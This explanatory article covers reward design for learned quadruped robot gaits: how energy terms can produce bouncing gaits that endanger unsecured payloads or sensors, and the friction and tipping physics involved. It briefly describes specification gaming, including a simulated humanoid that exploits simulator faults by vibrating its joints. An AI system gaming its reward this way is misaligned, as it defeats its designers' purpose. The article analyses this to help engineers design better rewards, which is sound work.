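# Reward design against energy-efficient robot gaits that endanger payloads

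## How does a robot learn a gait from a reward?

A quadruped robot is a four-legged machine, usually with three motors in each leg, that can climb stairs and cross broken ground where wheels get stuck. It can carry cameras, laser scanners, tools or parcels. It runs on a battery, so engineers care how much energy it uses per metre. Many of them now use reinforcement learning instead of writing the walking motion by hand. A program tries out movements in a simulator, gets a numerical score for each, and gradually shifts towards the movements that score well.

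The reward is a score for the robot's movement. If it favours speed and low energy use, the robot may learn to bound or gallop in a way that shakes a camera or throws off a parcel, because the score does not account for either object. Few studies have followed the whole process from the reward to its effect on the payload. Most of the evidence concerns single steps, the first of which is how the robot learns.

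### Observations, actions and return

The robot learns a policy, which is a controller that turns sensor readings into joint commands many times a second. In practice, it is a fairly small neural network. *Learning to Walk With Less* (Affonso, Tommaselli and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent and quite standard example, tested only in simulation. At each step, the policy receives 48 numbers: the angles and speeds of the twelve joints, the direction of gravity relative to the trunk (the robot's body, which papers also call the base or torso), the trunk's linear and rotational velocity, the velocity the operator has commanded, and the policy's own previous output.

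The policy's output is twelve target angles, one per joint. A simple controller then turns each target into a torque:

torque = k_p × (target angle − measured angle) − k_d × joint speed

The gains k_p and k_d are constants, so the motor behaves like a damped spring pulling the joint towards the target. The joint never reaches the target during the motion, as Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*. The targets are a way of commanding force. The policy can run at 50 steps a second while the joint controller recomputes the torque a thousand times a second.

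After every time step, the simulator computes the reward, a single number. Training maximises the discounted return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with the reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k. With the common setting γ = 0.99 and 50 steps a second, a reward one second away counts for about 61 per cent of its value, and one five seconds away for about 8 per cent. Falling over sharply reduces the return because the simulator ends the attempt when the trunk hits the ground, so the robot receives no further rewards.

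Most locomotion researchers train policies with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The current policy controls many simulated robots for a short time, with some randomness in its commands. For each command, PPO estimates how much better or worse the outcome was than the policy's usual result from that situation. It then adjusts the network to make the better commands more likely and the worse ones less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any command's probability by more than a set fraction (typically 20 per cent) in one update, which keeps a run of lucky results from ruining a working policy. The cycle then repeats with new data from the updated policy.

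Learning a gait takes a lot of practice. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues simulated 4,096 copies of ANYmal, a Swiss quadruped, in parallel on one graphics card (*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). Each update used 24 steps from every copy, and 1,500 updates took under 20 minutes. That is about 147 million steps, or 34 days of robot time.

Engineers then copy the finished policy to the real robot. The simulator only approximates the motors, delays and ground, and a policy can exploit the differences. Ha and colleagues describe how a simulated humanoid rewarded for forward motion often ends up vibrating its joints at high frequency and gliding along, which no hardware could copy. Engineers usually address this problem by varying the simulation enough that real conditions fall within its range. Rudin and colleagues drew ground friction at random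 between 0.5 and 1.25, added noise to the sensor readings, and pushed each robot every ten seconds, changing its speed by up to 1 m/s. Their policy climbed stairs on a real ANYmal, though they capped the commanded speed at 0.6 m/s.

### Gaits, duty factor and flight

A gait is the repeating order and timing in which the feet touch and leave the ground, and one full cycle is a stride. *Linking Gait Dynamics to Mechanical Cost of Legged Locomotion* (Lee and Harris, 2018) describes the main animal gaits, whose names roboticists have borrowed. In a walk, the feet land one at a time, about a quarter of a stride apart, typically in the order hind foot, forefoot on the same side, other hind foot, other forefoot. In a trot, diagonal pairs land together. In a bound, the two hind feet land together, and so do the two forefeet. A gallop is like a bound, except that the left and right feet of each pair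 land about 10 to 35 per cent of a stride apart. In a pronk, all four feet land at once.

The duty factor is the fraction of the stride that a foot spends on the ground. A flight phase is any part of the stride in which no foot is on the ground. A duty factor above 0.5 in either the front or the hind pair rules out flight, since one foot of that pair is then always down. Below 0.5, whether flight occurs depends on how the feet's ground contacts overlap in time. The rats in *Spinal control of locomotion before and after spinal cord injury* galloped at a duty factor of 0.40 without a flight phase.

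A trot can also have a flight phase. *A Review of Biomechanical Gait Classification* (Clayton and Hobbs, 2019) gives an average flight phase of 76 milliseconds, about 9 per cent of the stride, for dressage horses in a collected trot, while horses jogging at 1.1 m/s have none. Biomechanists therefore count the trot among the "bouncing" gaits. A narrower sense is more useful for loads, so from here on a bouncing gait means a bound, gallop, pronk or hop that has a flight phase.

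### Power and cost of transport

The mechanical power of a joint is its torque multiplied by its speed of rotation, so a knee that exerts 10 newton-metres while turning at 3 radians a second delivers 30 watts. Adding up the joints gives the robot's mechanical power. To compare speeds or robots, researchers divide by weight and forward speed and get the cost of transport:

cost of transport = power ÷ (mass × g × speed)

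The units cancel. The figure is the energy spent per unit of weight and distance.

*Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the cost of transport, or energy used per unit of weight and distance, for learned controllers that each keep to one gait. At 2 m/s it is 1.16 for the trot and 1.08 for the pronk. A 15 kg robot weighs 147 newtons, so the trot uses 1.16 × 147 × 2 ≈ 341 watts and the pronk about 318. At 0.5 m/s the trot uses less power than the pronk, 80 watts compared with 110. The gait that uses the least energy therefore depends on speed. Whether a reward for saving energy produces that gait is a separate question.

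Such figures are hard to compare between papers. On a real Unitree Go2, a popular commercial quadruped of roughly that mass, *Dynamics Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion via Intrinsic Dynamics Head* (2026) reports mean mechanical power of only 14.5 to 16.7 watts, depending on the controller. The result also depends on the robot's speed, the source of the torque readings and the treatment of braking joints. A braking joint turns against its own torque, so its power is negative. Some authors take the absolute value, while others let it cancel the work of the other joints. Mechanical power also excludes much of the power the battery supplies. For a person walking slowly, Lee and Harris put the mechanical cost of transport at about 0.05 and the total at about 0.41.

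### The reward as a weighted sum

For nearly every reward in this field, the engineer picks several measurable quantities, multiplies each by a weight, and adds them up. Affonso and colleagues used the nine terms below for the Unitree Go1 and Go2.

| Reward term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and sideways speed | exp(−squared error against the command) | 1.5 |
| Turning speed | exp(−squared error against the command) | 0.75 |
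| Vertical speed of the trunk | square | −2.0 |
| Rolling and pitching speed | square | −0.05 |
| Tilt of the trunk | square | −2.5 |
| Joint torque | sum of squares | −0.0002 |
| Joint acceleration | sum of squares | −0.00000025 |
| Change in commands between steps | square | −0.01 |
| Feet in the air | count over the four feet | 0.25 |

The first two terms describe the task. The others are regularising terms, which keep the motion smooth and within the hardware's limits. The list has no true energy term, which would subtract an estimate of the motors' power or energy use. Squared torque is a reasonable substitute, since a motor that holds a leg still under load draws current even though its mechanical power is zero. *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending* (2026) uses both. One term subtracts torque times joint speed, summed over the twelve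 joints, and another subtracts squared torque. Torque times speed is negative when a joint brakes, and the first term keeps that sign, so braking raises the reward as if it recharged the battery.

No term in the table specifies a gait. PPO trains the policy to increase the total of the terms, and the gait is whatever motion does that. Rudin and colleagues used nine very similar terms and found that their policy always settled into a trot. Until they tuned the weights, the robot often dragged a leg or held its trunk too high or too low.

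The weights determine how much a gain in one term can offset a loss in another. If a Go2's twelve joints each hold a steady 5 newton-metres, the squared torques add up to 300 and the torque term subtracts 0.06 from the reward at each step. That torque is slightly above the averages of 3.8 to 4.6 that *Dynamics Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion via Intrinsic Dynamics Head* records on the real robot. Bobbing up and down at a typical 0.1 m/s subtracts another 0.02, so, all else being equal, it raises the total reward only if it lets the joints drop below about 4.1 newton-metres. Bobbing at 0.3 m/s subtracts 0.18, which is more than the entire torque penalty, so no reduction in torque could make up for it. But if a designer makes the torque weight ten times larger to save battery, the same 0.3 m/s of bobbing raises the total reward once torque falls below about 4.2 newton-metres. This is arithmetic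 on a published reward, not an experiment, and a real gait would change several other terms at the same time, but it shows that changing one weight can make the robot earn more reward by bobbing than by staying level.

Large reward terms also tend to crowd out small ones. Affonso and colleagues trained a policy with ordinary PPO to compare with their own variant. After 300 rounds of training, it could not yet walk forward effectively. By the final stages, towards round 500, it prioritised following speed commands over the quality of its motion, and it still did poorly on regularising terms such as a level trunk and foot timing. They attribute this to speed tracking being the largest term in the reward.

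Roboticists loosely call choosing the reward terms and tuning their weights "reward shaping". (Strictly, the name covers only additions that leave the best policy unchanged, whereas most of the penalties above are meant to change it.) Ha and colleagues say that there are no general rules for choosing the terms, and that balancing task terms against regularising terms is laborious. A weight that suits one task also may not suit the next. In *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (2025), a torque penalty with a tuned weight of 0.0002 did about as well as the paper's own energy-saving method when a real Go2 stood still, but there was a significant gap between the two when the robot walked at 0.5 m/s.

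### Three things called payload

The word "payload" covers three cases that put quite different demands on a gait.

The easiest payload is a fixed mass, such as a battery pack or an arm bolted to the trunk, because it moves with the trunk and the simulator can treat it as part of the robot. Rudin and colleagues attached an arm to their simulated ANYmal, which added about 20 per cent to its weight, and retrained the policy without changing the reward. The retrained policy performed about as well as the original. However, the policy may not have access to the payload's weight, which Ha and colleagues call nearly impossible to measure accurately in the field. A common solution is to vary the robot's mass at random during training.

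A mounted sensor is usually light and bolted down, so it will not fall off, but its readings can become less accurate. Rudin and colleagues' real robot mapped the ground from laser scans, and errors in the map caused trouble mainly at high speed, so they limited the robot to 0.6 m/s. They do not attribute those errors to trunk shaking in particular, so their experience is at most a hint that gait affects sensor readings.

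The third case is the unsecured payload, a box or tray held on the robot's back only by friction. It has its own position and speed, and it can slide or tip while the trunk under it keeps moving. Neither the 48 numbers that Affonso and colleagues feed to their policy nor the nine terms of the reward include anything about such a box. If an engineer added a box to the simulator without changing the reward, a policy that dropped the box would incur no penalty for the loss itself, and the lighter robot would then need less torque.

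## Why can rewarding energy efficiency produce a gait that ignores the load?

During training, a box on the robot's back matters only if what happens to it changes some term of the reward. Take a short reward that favours speed and subtracts energy:

reward per step = speed score − w × motor power

Suppose a robot can run at 1.5 m/s with either of two gaits, one that keeps the trunk level and uses 131 watts and one that bounces and uses 130. Their speed scores are equal, so the bouncing gait earns w × 1 watt more reward at every step. The reward formula doesn't include the box, so this difference stays the same even if the box falls off in the first stride. If both gaits used the same power, their rewards would tie, and chance events early in training would decide which one the robot learned.

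A larger w widens the bouncing gait's lead and a smaller one narrows it, but no positive value reverses the order. Only another term that differs between the two gaits can reverse it.

A simulated load can still affect the reward indirectly. Dropping a heavy box reduces the motors' work, but a box that slides to one side may tip the robot over and end the attempt. This gives the policy some incentive to keep a heavy box in place.

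AI researchers call this kind of error reward misspecification, meaning that the reward leaves out or misstates something the designer wanted. When a trained system scores well on the reward as written but defeats its purpose, they call it specification gaming. Ha and colleagues' simulated humanoid, which vibrated its joints to glide along, is a clear case because it exploited faults in the simulator. The bouncing quadruped is a milder case because its gait is physically possible, saves energy, and would be fine if the robot carried nothing.

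### A gallop from a two-term reward

One of the earliest learned gallops on a real robot came from a reward about as short as the one above. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, trained the Minitaur, a small quadruped with two motors per leg, to maximise

reward per step = distance gained − 0.008 × energy used

with distance in metres and energy in joules. At that weight, 125 joules cancel one metre of progress. An attempt ended after 1,000 steps, about six seconds, or when the trunk tilted by more than 0.5 radians (29 degrees). Below that angle, the robot could pitch and bob at no cost except the energy involved.

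The first simulation produced only a slow walk. A gallop appeared after the team added a realistic motor model and the delay between sensing and acting. When they repeated the training with different settings and random seeds, most runs ended in a gallop, and a few produced trots, paces (in which the two legs on one side move together) or stranger gaits. The gallop reached 1.34 m/s in simulation and 1.18 m/s on the real robot.

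The measurements do not support the conclusion that the robot galloped because galloping saved energy. On the real Minitaur, the learned gallop used 189 watts at 1.18 m/s, or 160 joules per metre, while a learned trot used 72 watts at 0.60 m/s, or 120 joules per metre. At the published weight, the trot's reward would be about 0.03 a second and the gallop's about −0.33, which is worse than standing still. The simulated gallop therefore probably used much less power than the real one, or the two power figures are defined differently. At 1.34 m/s, the simulated gallop would have to use less than 168 watts to get a positive reward. The paper gives no simulated power, so readers cannot check which gait scored higher in training. A simpler explanation for the gallop is that the reward's first term rewards distance with no upper limit on speed. The energy term did reduce each gait's power use. The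 learned gallop used 35 per cent less power than a hand-designed gallop of similar speed, and the learned trot used 23 per cent less than a hand-designed trot.

The trot needed help. Tan and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to obtain one through reward shaping, so they left the reward alone and changed the controller:

command = reference motion + correction from the policy

The reference trot used a pair of sine waves at two cycles a second for one diagonal pair of legs, and the same waves shifted by half a cycle for the other. With the reference alone, the real Minitaur could not move forward. It lost its balance and sat down on its hind legs. The policy could adjust each leg command by up to 0.25 radians, half the range it had when learning from scratch, which was enough to keep the robot upright without losing the trot.

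The gallop was twice as fast, but Tan and colleagues give user control as the reason to want the trot, since an engineer may want to specify a gait's style or ground clearance. They do not mention payloads or connect the choice of gait with the quality of sensor readings.

None of the other learning papers in this section shows an energy reward causing a robot to lose its load either. *AllGaits* (Bellegarda, Shafiee and Ijspeert, 2024) comes closest. It finds that the gait with the lowest cost of transport is not the one with the steadiest trunk, and suggests that a trot might suit a fragile load at low speed. The link from an energy reward to a lost payload is therefore an inference. The reward formulas in these papers omit the load, and several experiments show bouncing gaits emerging from them, but the experimenters did not put a loose object on the robot's back.

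### Terms that steady the trunk by accident

Short rewards can lead to galloping, but many learned robots trot. One reason is that the usual speed term already discourages bouncing. It compares the trunk's speed with the command at every time step, so a trunk that surges and slows within each stride loses reward even if its average speed is right. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) attributes the trots in most earlier work to the nearly constant trunk velocity that trotting allows. When that project rewarded the robot for reaching a position and stopped scoring its speed along the way, the robot learned an asymmetric three-phase gait instead of a trot.

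Explicit trunk terms have a similar effect. In *Trajectory Optimization Through Contacts and Automatic Gait Discovery for Quadrupeds* (2016), a solver planned motions for HyQ, a hydraulic quadruped, with no preset schedule for when each foot should touch the ground. With little time to reach the goal and no penalty on the trunk's orientation, the solver produced a gallop with a lot of pitching. With more time and a term that encouraged smoother trunk motion, it produced a trot, and intermediate weights gave a gallop that turned into a trot. The researchers changed the time and the trunk term together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

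None of these terms refers to a load, so they protect it only as much as a steady trunk does. A designer who removes them to simplify the reward also removes that protection.

### Walk, trot and bounce

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, did simplify the reward. They wanted to know whether saving energy would be enough to produce the gaits of animals, and trained a Unitree A1, a quadruped of about 12 kg, with

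reward = 20 × target speed − 20 × |speed error| − (sideways speed)² − (turning speed)² − 0.04 × motor power

The first term is a constant bonus for staying upright. No term covers vertical speed, pitching or rolling. The team trained a separate policy for each of three target speeds, using the same reward weights. They then compared each policy's energy use in simulation with that of a model-predictive controller, which plans the forces on the feet for a gait that the engineer has fixed in advance.

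| Target speed | Gait that emerged | Learned policy, joules per metre | Predictive controller, joules per metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The "bounce" began as a gallop. After a few seconds the robot began landing on all four feet at about the same time, which is close to a pronk. It spent roughly half of each cycle in the air, when nothing presses an unsecured box against the trunk. The real A1 used the same foot pattern, at an average of 1.7 m/s.

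A bounce at 1.5 m/s uses more than twice as much energy per metre as a trot at 0.9 m/s, but the policy had to run at the speed it was given, so the useful comparison is between gaits at the same speed. Using the predictive controller, Fu and colleagues found that as speed rose above the trot's best, around 0.9 m/s, trotting came to use more energy than bouncing. Of these learning experiments, this one comes closest to the two gaits described at the start of this section.

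The reward weights determine how much an energy saving adds to the reward. At the fast setting, the bouncing policy used about 130 watts, which subtracted 5.2 from a total reward of roughly 24 per step. Saving one watt adds 0.04, less than 0.2 per cent of the total. In principle that is enough to decide between two otherwise equal gaits, but PPO works from noisy estimates and could easily miss it. Saving 13 watts, or 10 per cent, adds about as much as cutting the speed error by 0.026 m/s, and PPO is more likely to detect that.

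The rules for ending training attempts early may also have shaped the gait. An attempt ended if the trunk pitched by more than 0.2 radians (11 degrees), rolled by more than 0.4 radians, or sank below 28 cm. Ending early forfeited the bonus of 30 per step, so the robot had a strong incentive to stay within these limits. They restricted pitching tightly and set a minimum trunk height but no maximum. This may be why the robot learned to hop on four feet rather than rock from front to back, though the experiment did not test this.

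Fu and colleagues also strapped two half-litre bottles of water to the robot, 1 kg in all and twice the largest load in that policy's training, and it kept its walk and its trot. They did not try the bounce with this load, because an operator has to be ready to snatch the robot off the ground at high speed, and the extra kilogram made that too slow. That is a sensible reason, but the bounce under load is the case of most interest here. Even a successful test would have shown little about a loose load, because the bottles could not slide.

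An energy term does not reliably produce the bouncing gait. When the same team trained one policy for the whole range of speeds, the policy learned only to walk and trot, and it trotted at high speed even though that wasted energy. The team attributed this to the difficulty of learning several gaits at once. To get all three gaits into one policy, they had it imitate the three separate policies early in training, then phased out the imitation.

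### A single policy, and a different fast gait

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, later got several gaits from one policy without imitation. They suspected that a fixed weight on power was the problem, since power rises with speed and a weight that suits a walk is wrong for a run. Their energy term uses energy per unit of distance instead. For motion in a straight line it is

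energy term = exp(−energy per metre ÷ 1000)

with energy in joules. The term always lies between 0 and 1, like the speed term. Cutting consumption from 200 to 100 joules per metre raises it from 0.82 to 0.90, which offsets a speed error of about 0.15 m/s. The designer can still overdo it. With the energy term multiplied by 1.5, the simulated robot stopped moving when the command exceeded 1.9 m/s.

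With a multiplier of 1, a real Unitree Go1 walked at low speed and began to trot at about 1.1 m/s. From about 1.7 m/s it changed to what the paper calls a fly-trot, in which diagonal legs still move together but all four feet leave the ground between steps. It did not bound or pronk at any speed up to 2.5 m/s.

Two energy rewards, on robots of similar size, led to different fast gaits. The rewards differ in more than scaling. Liang and colleagues included a penalty on the trunk's orientation and counted braking as energy use. Fu and colleagues used the signed sum, in which braking offsets part of the energy penalty. Lifting a 12 kg robot by 5 cm takes 5.9 joules. If the legs absorb the fall by braking, the signed sum subtracts up to 5.9 joules, so the total for the hop can be almost zero, apart from losses at impact. If braking counts as energy use, the total for the same hop is up to 11.8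 joules. The signed formula should therefore penalize bouncing gaits less. Neither team tested this, but it would be easy to test by training the same robot twice and changing only the sign convention.

### Where bouncing saves energy

Trajectory optimisation searches directly for the most efficient gait, which a learned policy may miss. Without using a policy or random exploration, a solver looks for one repeating stride that uses as little energy as possible while satisfying the equations of motion and staying within the motors' limits.

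Alqaham, Cheng and Gan (2023), in *Energetic Analysis on the Optimal Bounding Gaits of Quadrupedal Robots*, did this for a detailed model of the A1. They compared a pronk with three bounds, which had a flight phase with the legs gathered under the body, a flight phase with the legs stretched out, or both. They counted braking as energy use. The pronk had the lowest cost of transport, 0.33, at around 1.1 m/s. The bound with two flight phases had the lowest of the four gaits from 1.3 to 4.5 m/s, although at about 0.5 m/s its cost of transport was 50 per cent higher than the others'.

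Their explanation is that, in this model at least, the robot saves energy by letting its trunk rock freely, which matters for anything that sits on the trunk. A rigid trunk on four legs has a natural rate of rocking, which for the A1 is about five cycles a second. The bound with two flight phases keeps to that rate at nearly all speeds. The other bounds move away from it as they speed up, and the thigh motors then have to use energy to bring the trunk's rotation into step with the feet.

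The same group then examined gallops in *16 Ways to Gallop* (Alqaham, Cheng and Gan, 2025). Below 1.5 m/s, the most energy-efficient gallop had no flight phase. At 0.5 m/s its cost of transport was 0.18, compared with 0.5 for a gallop with two flight phases. Between 2 and 3 m/s, all the gallops had a cost of transport of about 0.2. Above 3 m/s, the gallop with two flight phases was the most efficient, and by 5.5 m/s the others had at least twice its cost of transport.

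At 5 m/s, this lowest-energy gallop also pitched the most, through 16 to 20 degrees compared with 10 for the gallop without flight. But it rolled less, through 4 to 5.5 degrees compared with 8 to 10. Whether less roll makes up for more pitch depends on the load. A physics simulation with a working controller reproduced the general pattern, but its strides used much more energy than the optimised ones and pitched less (an average of 7 degrees at about 1 m/s, compared with 12 in the optimisation).

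Neither study included a trot or a load, so they show which bouncing gait uses the least energy but not whether any of them uses less than a trot. The evidence on that is mixed. With the fixed-gait controllers described earlier, the pronk used slightly less energy than the trot at 2 m/s. But Bellegarda and colleagues trained one policy to perform nine gaits on a simulated Go1 and measured each at speeds from 0.3 to 3 m/s, with 100 combinations of body height, foot clearance and foot position. The walk used the least energy up to 0.9 m/s and the pace used the least at higher speeds, so no bouncing gait was the most efficient at any speed. However, their reward penalised vertical speed and trunk rotation, which may have kept the policy from learning the most efficient version of a bound.

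### Why training with extra weight does not help

Most of these teams varied the robot's mass during training, but this doesn't necessarily prepare it to carry things. Fu and colleagues added a "payload" of 0 to 0.5 kg, or up to 6 kg for rough ground, and moved the centre of mass by up to 15 cm. Liang and colleagues varied the mass by −0.1 to 3 kg, and Bellegarda and colleagues added up to 5 kg to the trunk.

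In each case the extra mass is fixed to the trunk, and the simulation applies whatever force is needed to keep it there, including a downward pull when the trunk drops away beneath it. A real box held by friction gets no such pull. Because the simulated mass cannot slide, tip or fall, the policy never loses a load during training and cannot learn which movements would cause it to.

Training on many masses maximises the average return across them, but this does not help either, because the return for each mass still consists of the same speed and energy terms. If a bounce uses less energy than a level gait at every mass in the range, it also has a higher average return.

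If the reward penalizes braking, extra mass increases the energy penalty for bouncing, because the motors have to lift the mass in every stride. Raising 3 kg by 5 cm takes about 1.5 joules, which could favour a flatter gait when two gaits earn similar rewards. But the effect is the same for a bolted battery as for a loose parcel of the same mass, and it is almost zero for a light object such as a cup or a small camera.

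Fu and colleagues' robot used a second network to infer properties such as the load and the centre of mass from recent motion. The policy adjusted its commands accordingly, which let the robot cope with the water bottles. If a box slid backwards on such a robot, the network might detect the shift in the centre of mass and help the robot stay on its feet, but nothing in the reward would lead the policy to stop the slide.

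In the published settings, the simulator redraws the physical parameters with a probability of 0.02. If that applies at every control step, the payload changed about twice a second, sometimes to almost nothing. The policy learned to carry on after its load vanished. This kind of training helps make a robot robust, but a delivery robot should not carry on as normal after losing its load.

### When an energy term calms the gait

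Experiments suggest that dropping the energy term would often make matters worse. When Liang and colleagues set its weight to zero and kept the rest of the reward, the robot bounced at every speed, with all four feet landing and leaving the ground almost together. It also tended to bounce on rough slopes, where the energy term restored a trot. These results are the strongest evidence against the idea that rewarding efficiency simply causes bouncing. Lifting the trunk takes work, so the energy term discourages it at low and moderate speeds.

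Fu and colleagues saw something similar. Without the energy term, their policies tapped the feet at high frequency, a motion that could burn out real motors. With it, torque, changes in torque, foot slip, joint speed and command size all fell during training, although the reward had no separate penalties for them, as other designers' rewards do. This is an advantage of a short reward, but all of these quantities describe the legs and feet, while a load responds to the motion of the trunk.

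Bouncing gaits are not the worst choice on some measures of trunk motion. *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) had a policy choose among gaits under different rewards. When rewarded for a low pitch rate, the policy still sometimes chose the bound, which also kept contact forces low compared with the other gaits. When the reward favoured large values of quantities such as energy use and vertical oscillation, the policy often chose the pronk. A designer who bans every bouncing gait by name may therefore exclude one that would suit a particular sensor.

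A robot may also bounce for reasons unrelated to energy. In *DeepTransition*, Shafiee, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2023) trained a simulated A1 to cross eight gaps, each 14 to 20 cm wide, with only 14 cm of ground between them. The robot trotted up to the first gap and then pronked across. Its cost of transport rose from 0.84 to 0.93 and the peak forces on its feet also increased, but it was less likely to fall in. When it had to keep to one gait, it succeeded in 48 per cent of attempts walking, 25 per cent bounding and 13 per cent trotting.

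They then trained 27 policies with low, medium and high weights on avoiding falls, saving energy and limiting foot forces. The best one had a high weight on avoiding falls and low weights on the other two, and crossed every gap in 2,400 attempts. Policies with a high weight on saving energy mostly stood still. Among four other policies that succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time, switching to pronking lowered the cost of transport in two and raised it in two.

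On flat ground, changing from a walk to a trot reduced both energy use and trunk rotation, so saving energy also helped keep the trunk steady. Over gaps, a pronk may be the safer gait even for a robot with a parcel on its back, since a fall would probably lose the parcel anyway. Cutting the energy weight to stop that pronking would treat the wrong cause, because the most successful policy already had a low energy weight.

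## When is an efficient gait unsafe for a load or a sensor?

Whether a bouncing gait does harm depends on what the robot carries. One hard stride can throw a loose box off the robot but leave a bolted battery unaffected, and a gait that blurs a camera's images may barely move the box. The robot's own stability is a poor guide to the payload's safety, because aggressive motion can upset a payload even when the robot stays stable, as Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

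### Sliding and tipping

Consider a box on a flat, level board on the robot's back. When the trunk speeds up or brakes, only friction makes the box follow. Friction can supply a force of at most μ × m × g, where μ is the friction coefficient between box and board and m is the mass of the box. Following the trunk takes a force of m × a. The mass cancels, so the box slides when

horizontal acceleration > μ × g

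If the friction coefficient between a box and the robot carrying it is 0.35, the box starts to slide when the robot's horizontal acceleration exceeds about 3.4 m/s², whatever the box weighs. A robot that goes from standstill to 1.5 m/s in half a second averages 3 m/s², which leaves little margin for the surges in acceleration within each stride.

A tall box may tip before it slides. Friction pushes on its base, below its centre of mass, and so tends to turn it over, while its weight holds it down. A uniform box that does not slide starts to tip when

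horizontal acceleration > g × width ÷ height

with the width measured along the direction of the acceleration. A box 20 cm wide and 40 cm tall tips at 4.9 m/s². On the board above it would slide first, at 3.4 m/s². A rubber mat with a coefficient of 0.8 would raise the sliding limit to 7.8 m/s², but the box would still tip at 4.9, so extra grip helps only up to that point.

Tilt also uses up some of the friction. If the board pitches by 10 degrees, gravity alone pulls the box along it at 1.7 m/s², half of what friction can resist. Beyond about 19 degrees, the box slides even when the robot stands still. But tilt in the right direction helps, as when a waiter leans a tray into a turn. In *Robust Nonprehensile Object Transport with Quadruped Robots*, Teimoorzadeh, Pretto and colleagues (2026) planned such motions for a cylinder standing on a quadruped's back. Their planner chooses the object's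 path and orientation together, keeping the force at four points around the base within the friction limit, with a margin for errors in the assumed mass, inertia and friction. A separate controller then calculates the forces on the feet.

The cylinder still slid, but about 50 per cent less than when the planner held its orientation fixed and about 30 per cent less than on a straight-line path. Teimoorzadeh and colleagues name body vibration and the foot impacts of a trot as sources of unpredictable changes in friction, so replacing a bound with a trot does not guarantee that a loose load will stay in place.

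### What a flight phase does to friction

The sliding formula assumes that the board pushes up on the box with a force equal to its weight. When the trunk also accelerates vertically, the box slides if

horizontal acceleration > μ × (g + upward acceleration)

If the trunk accelerates downwards at half of g, the limit drops from 3.4 to 1.7 m/s². During a flight phase, the trunk is in free fall, so its upward acceleration is −g and the bracket is zero. The board and the box fall together, so the board no longer presses on the box, and the box loses both friction and its resistance to tipping.

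The box keeps the velocity it had at take-off, so it does not fly off at once, but nothing corrects any movement relative to the board. A box already sliding at 0.1 m/s moves another centimetre during a 0.1-second flight. If the swinging legs change the trunk's rotation in mid-air, the board turns under the box, which may then land on an edge.

The landing is hard because the ground force, averaged over a stride, has to equal the robot's weight, or the robot would rise or sink from one stride to the next. If the robot is in the air for half the cycle, as it roughly was in Fu and colleagues' learned bounce, the mean ground force during stance is twice body weight. The mean force on the load is about the same multiple of the load's own weight. If the ground force rises and falls like half a sine wave, it peaks at about 3.1 times body weight.

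These vertical swings affect the friction needed at the feet as well as under the box. If the trunk stays level and the robot moves roughly as one rigid body, the forces on the feet and the box point in the same direction, so both need the same friction coefficient. Rubber feet usually grip better than a box on a smooth board, so a robot can brake without slipping while its box slides. A gait that barely avoids slipping at a coefficient of 0.5, the lowest ground friction in Rudin and colleagues' training, can dislodge a box whose coefficient is 0.35. Training on very slippery ground might therefore happen to protect a loose load, though none of these teams tested that.

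A gait can take away most of the friction on the box without any flight phase. A trunk that bobs 1 cm either side of its middle position four times a second accelerates at up to 6.3 m/s², which leaves the box with about a third of its normal friction at the top of each bob. The share of the stride spent in flight is more informative than the number of flights, because a gait with two flight phases may spend little time in the air. In the most efficient bound that Alqaham and colleagues found for the A1, each pair of feet was on the ground for about half of a 0.2-second stride. The front and hind pairs take turns in that gait, so both flights have to fit into the small part of the stride that remains.

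In the simplified model of *Breaking Symmetries Leads to Diverse Quadrupedal Gaits* (2023), a pronk has one flight phase per stride and no trunk rotation, because the front and hind legs move identically. A robot that pronked this way would pass any test based on pitch rate, but its load would become weightless once per stride.

These limits all apply to a rigid, uniform box with a single friction coefficient, placed at the centre of the trunk. Moving the box off centre can matter a great deal. If the trunk rocks by 2.7 degrees each way five times a second, which is the A1's natural rate, a box 20 cm in front of the centre moves up and down with a peak acceleration of 9.4 m/s². That is almost enough to lift it off the board, even without a flight phase.

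A robot can briefly exceed a limit without losing its load. Exceeding the sliding limit by 1 m/s² for 20 milliseconds shifts the box by only about 0.2 mm in that time. But if this happens in the same direction at every stride, with two strides a second, the box travels 2.4 cm in a minute. Some controllers assume that the load never comes off its support. *Feeling Through the Load* (2026) trains a quadruped to give way when somebody pushes the load on its back. Its model makes this assumption, but the paper acknowledges that a large enough force may still cause the robot to lose the load.

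### Loads that cannot slide

With a bolted load, the danger shifts to the robot's balance and motors. On a 12 kg robot whose front and hind hips are 40 cm apart, a 3 kg load bolted 10 cm behind the centre raises the weight on the hind legs from 6 kg to 8.25 kg. If the load sits 15 cm above the robot's centre of mass, it raises the combined centre of mass by 3 cm, so the robot tips over more easily on a slope. The load also makes the trunk harder to rotate, which should lower its natural rocking rate. A gait that saves energy by letting the unloaded trunk rock freely may therefore no longer save energy once the load is added.

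Motor limits depend mostly on how long each foot stays on the ground. If the legs share the work equally, the mean force on a leg during its stance is

robot's weight ÷ (4 × duty factor)

For the 15 kg total, the mean force on each leg is 74 newtons at a duty factor of 0.5 and 123 newtons at 0.3. The formula does not include the type of gait, so a trot and a pronk with the same duty factor put the same mean force on each leg, although the pronk throws the load into free fall and the trot need not. Similar leg forces can therefore accompany very different trunk motion, which is one reason to doubt that a penalty on motor torque would protect a load.

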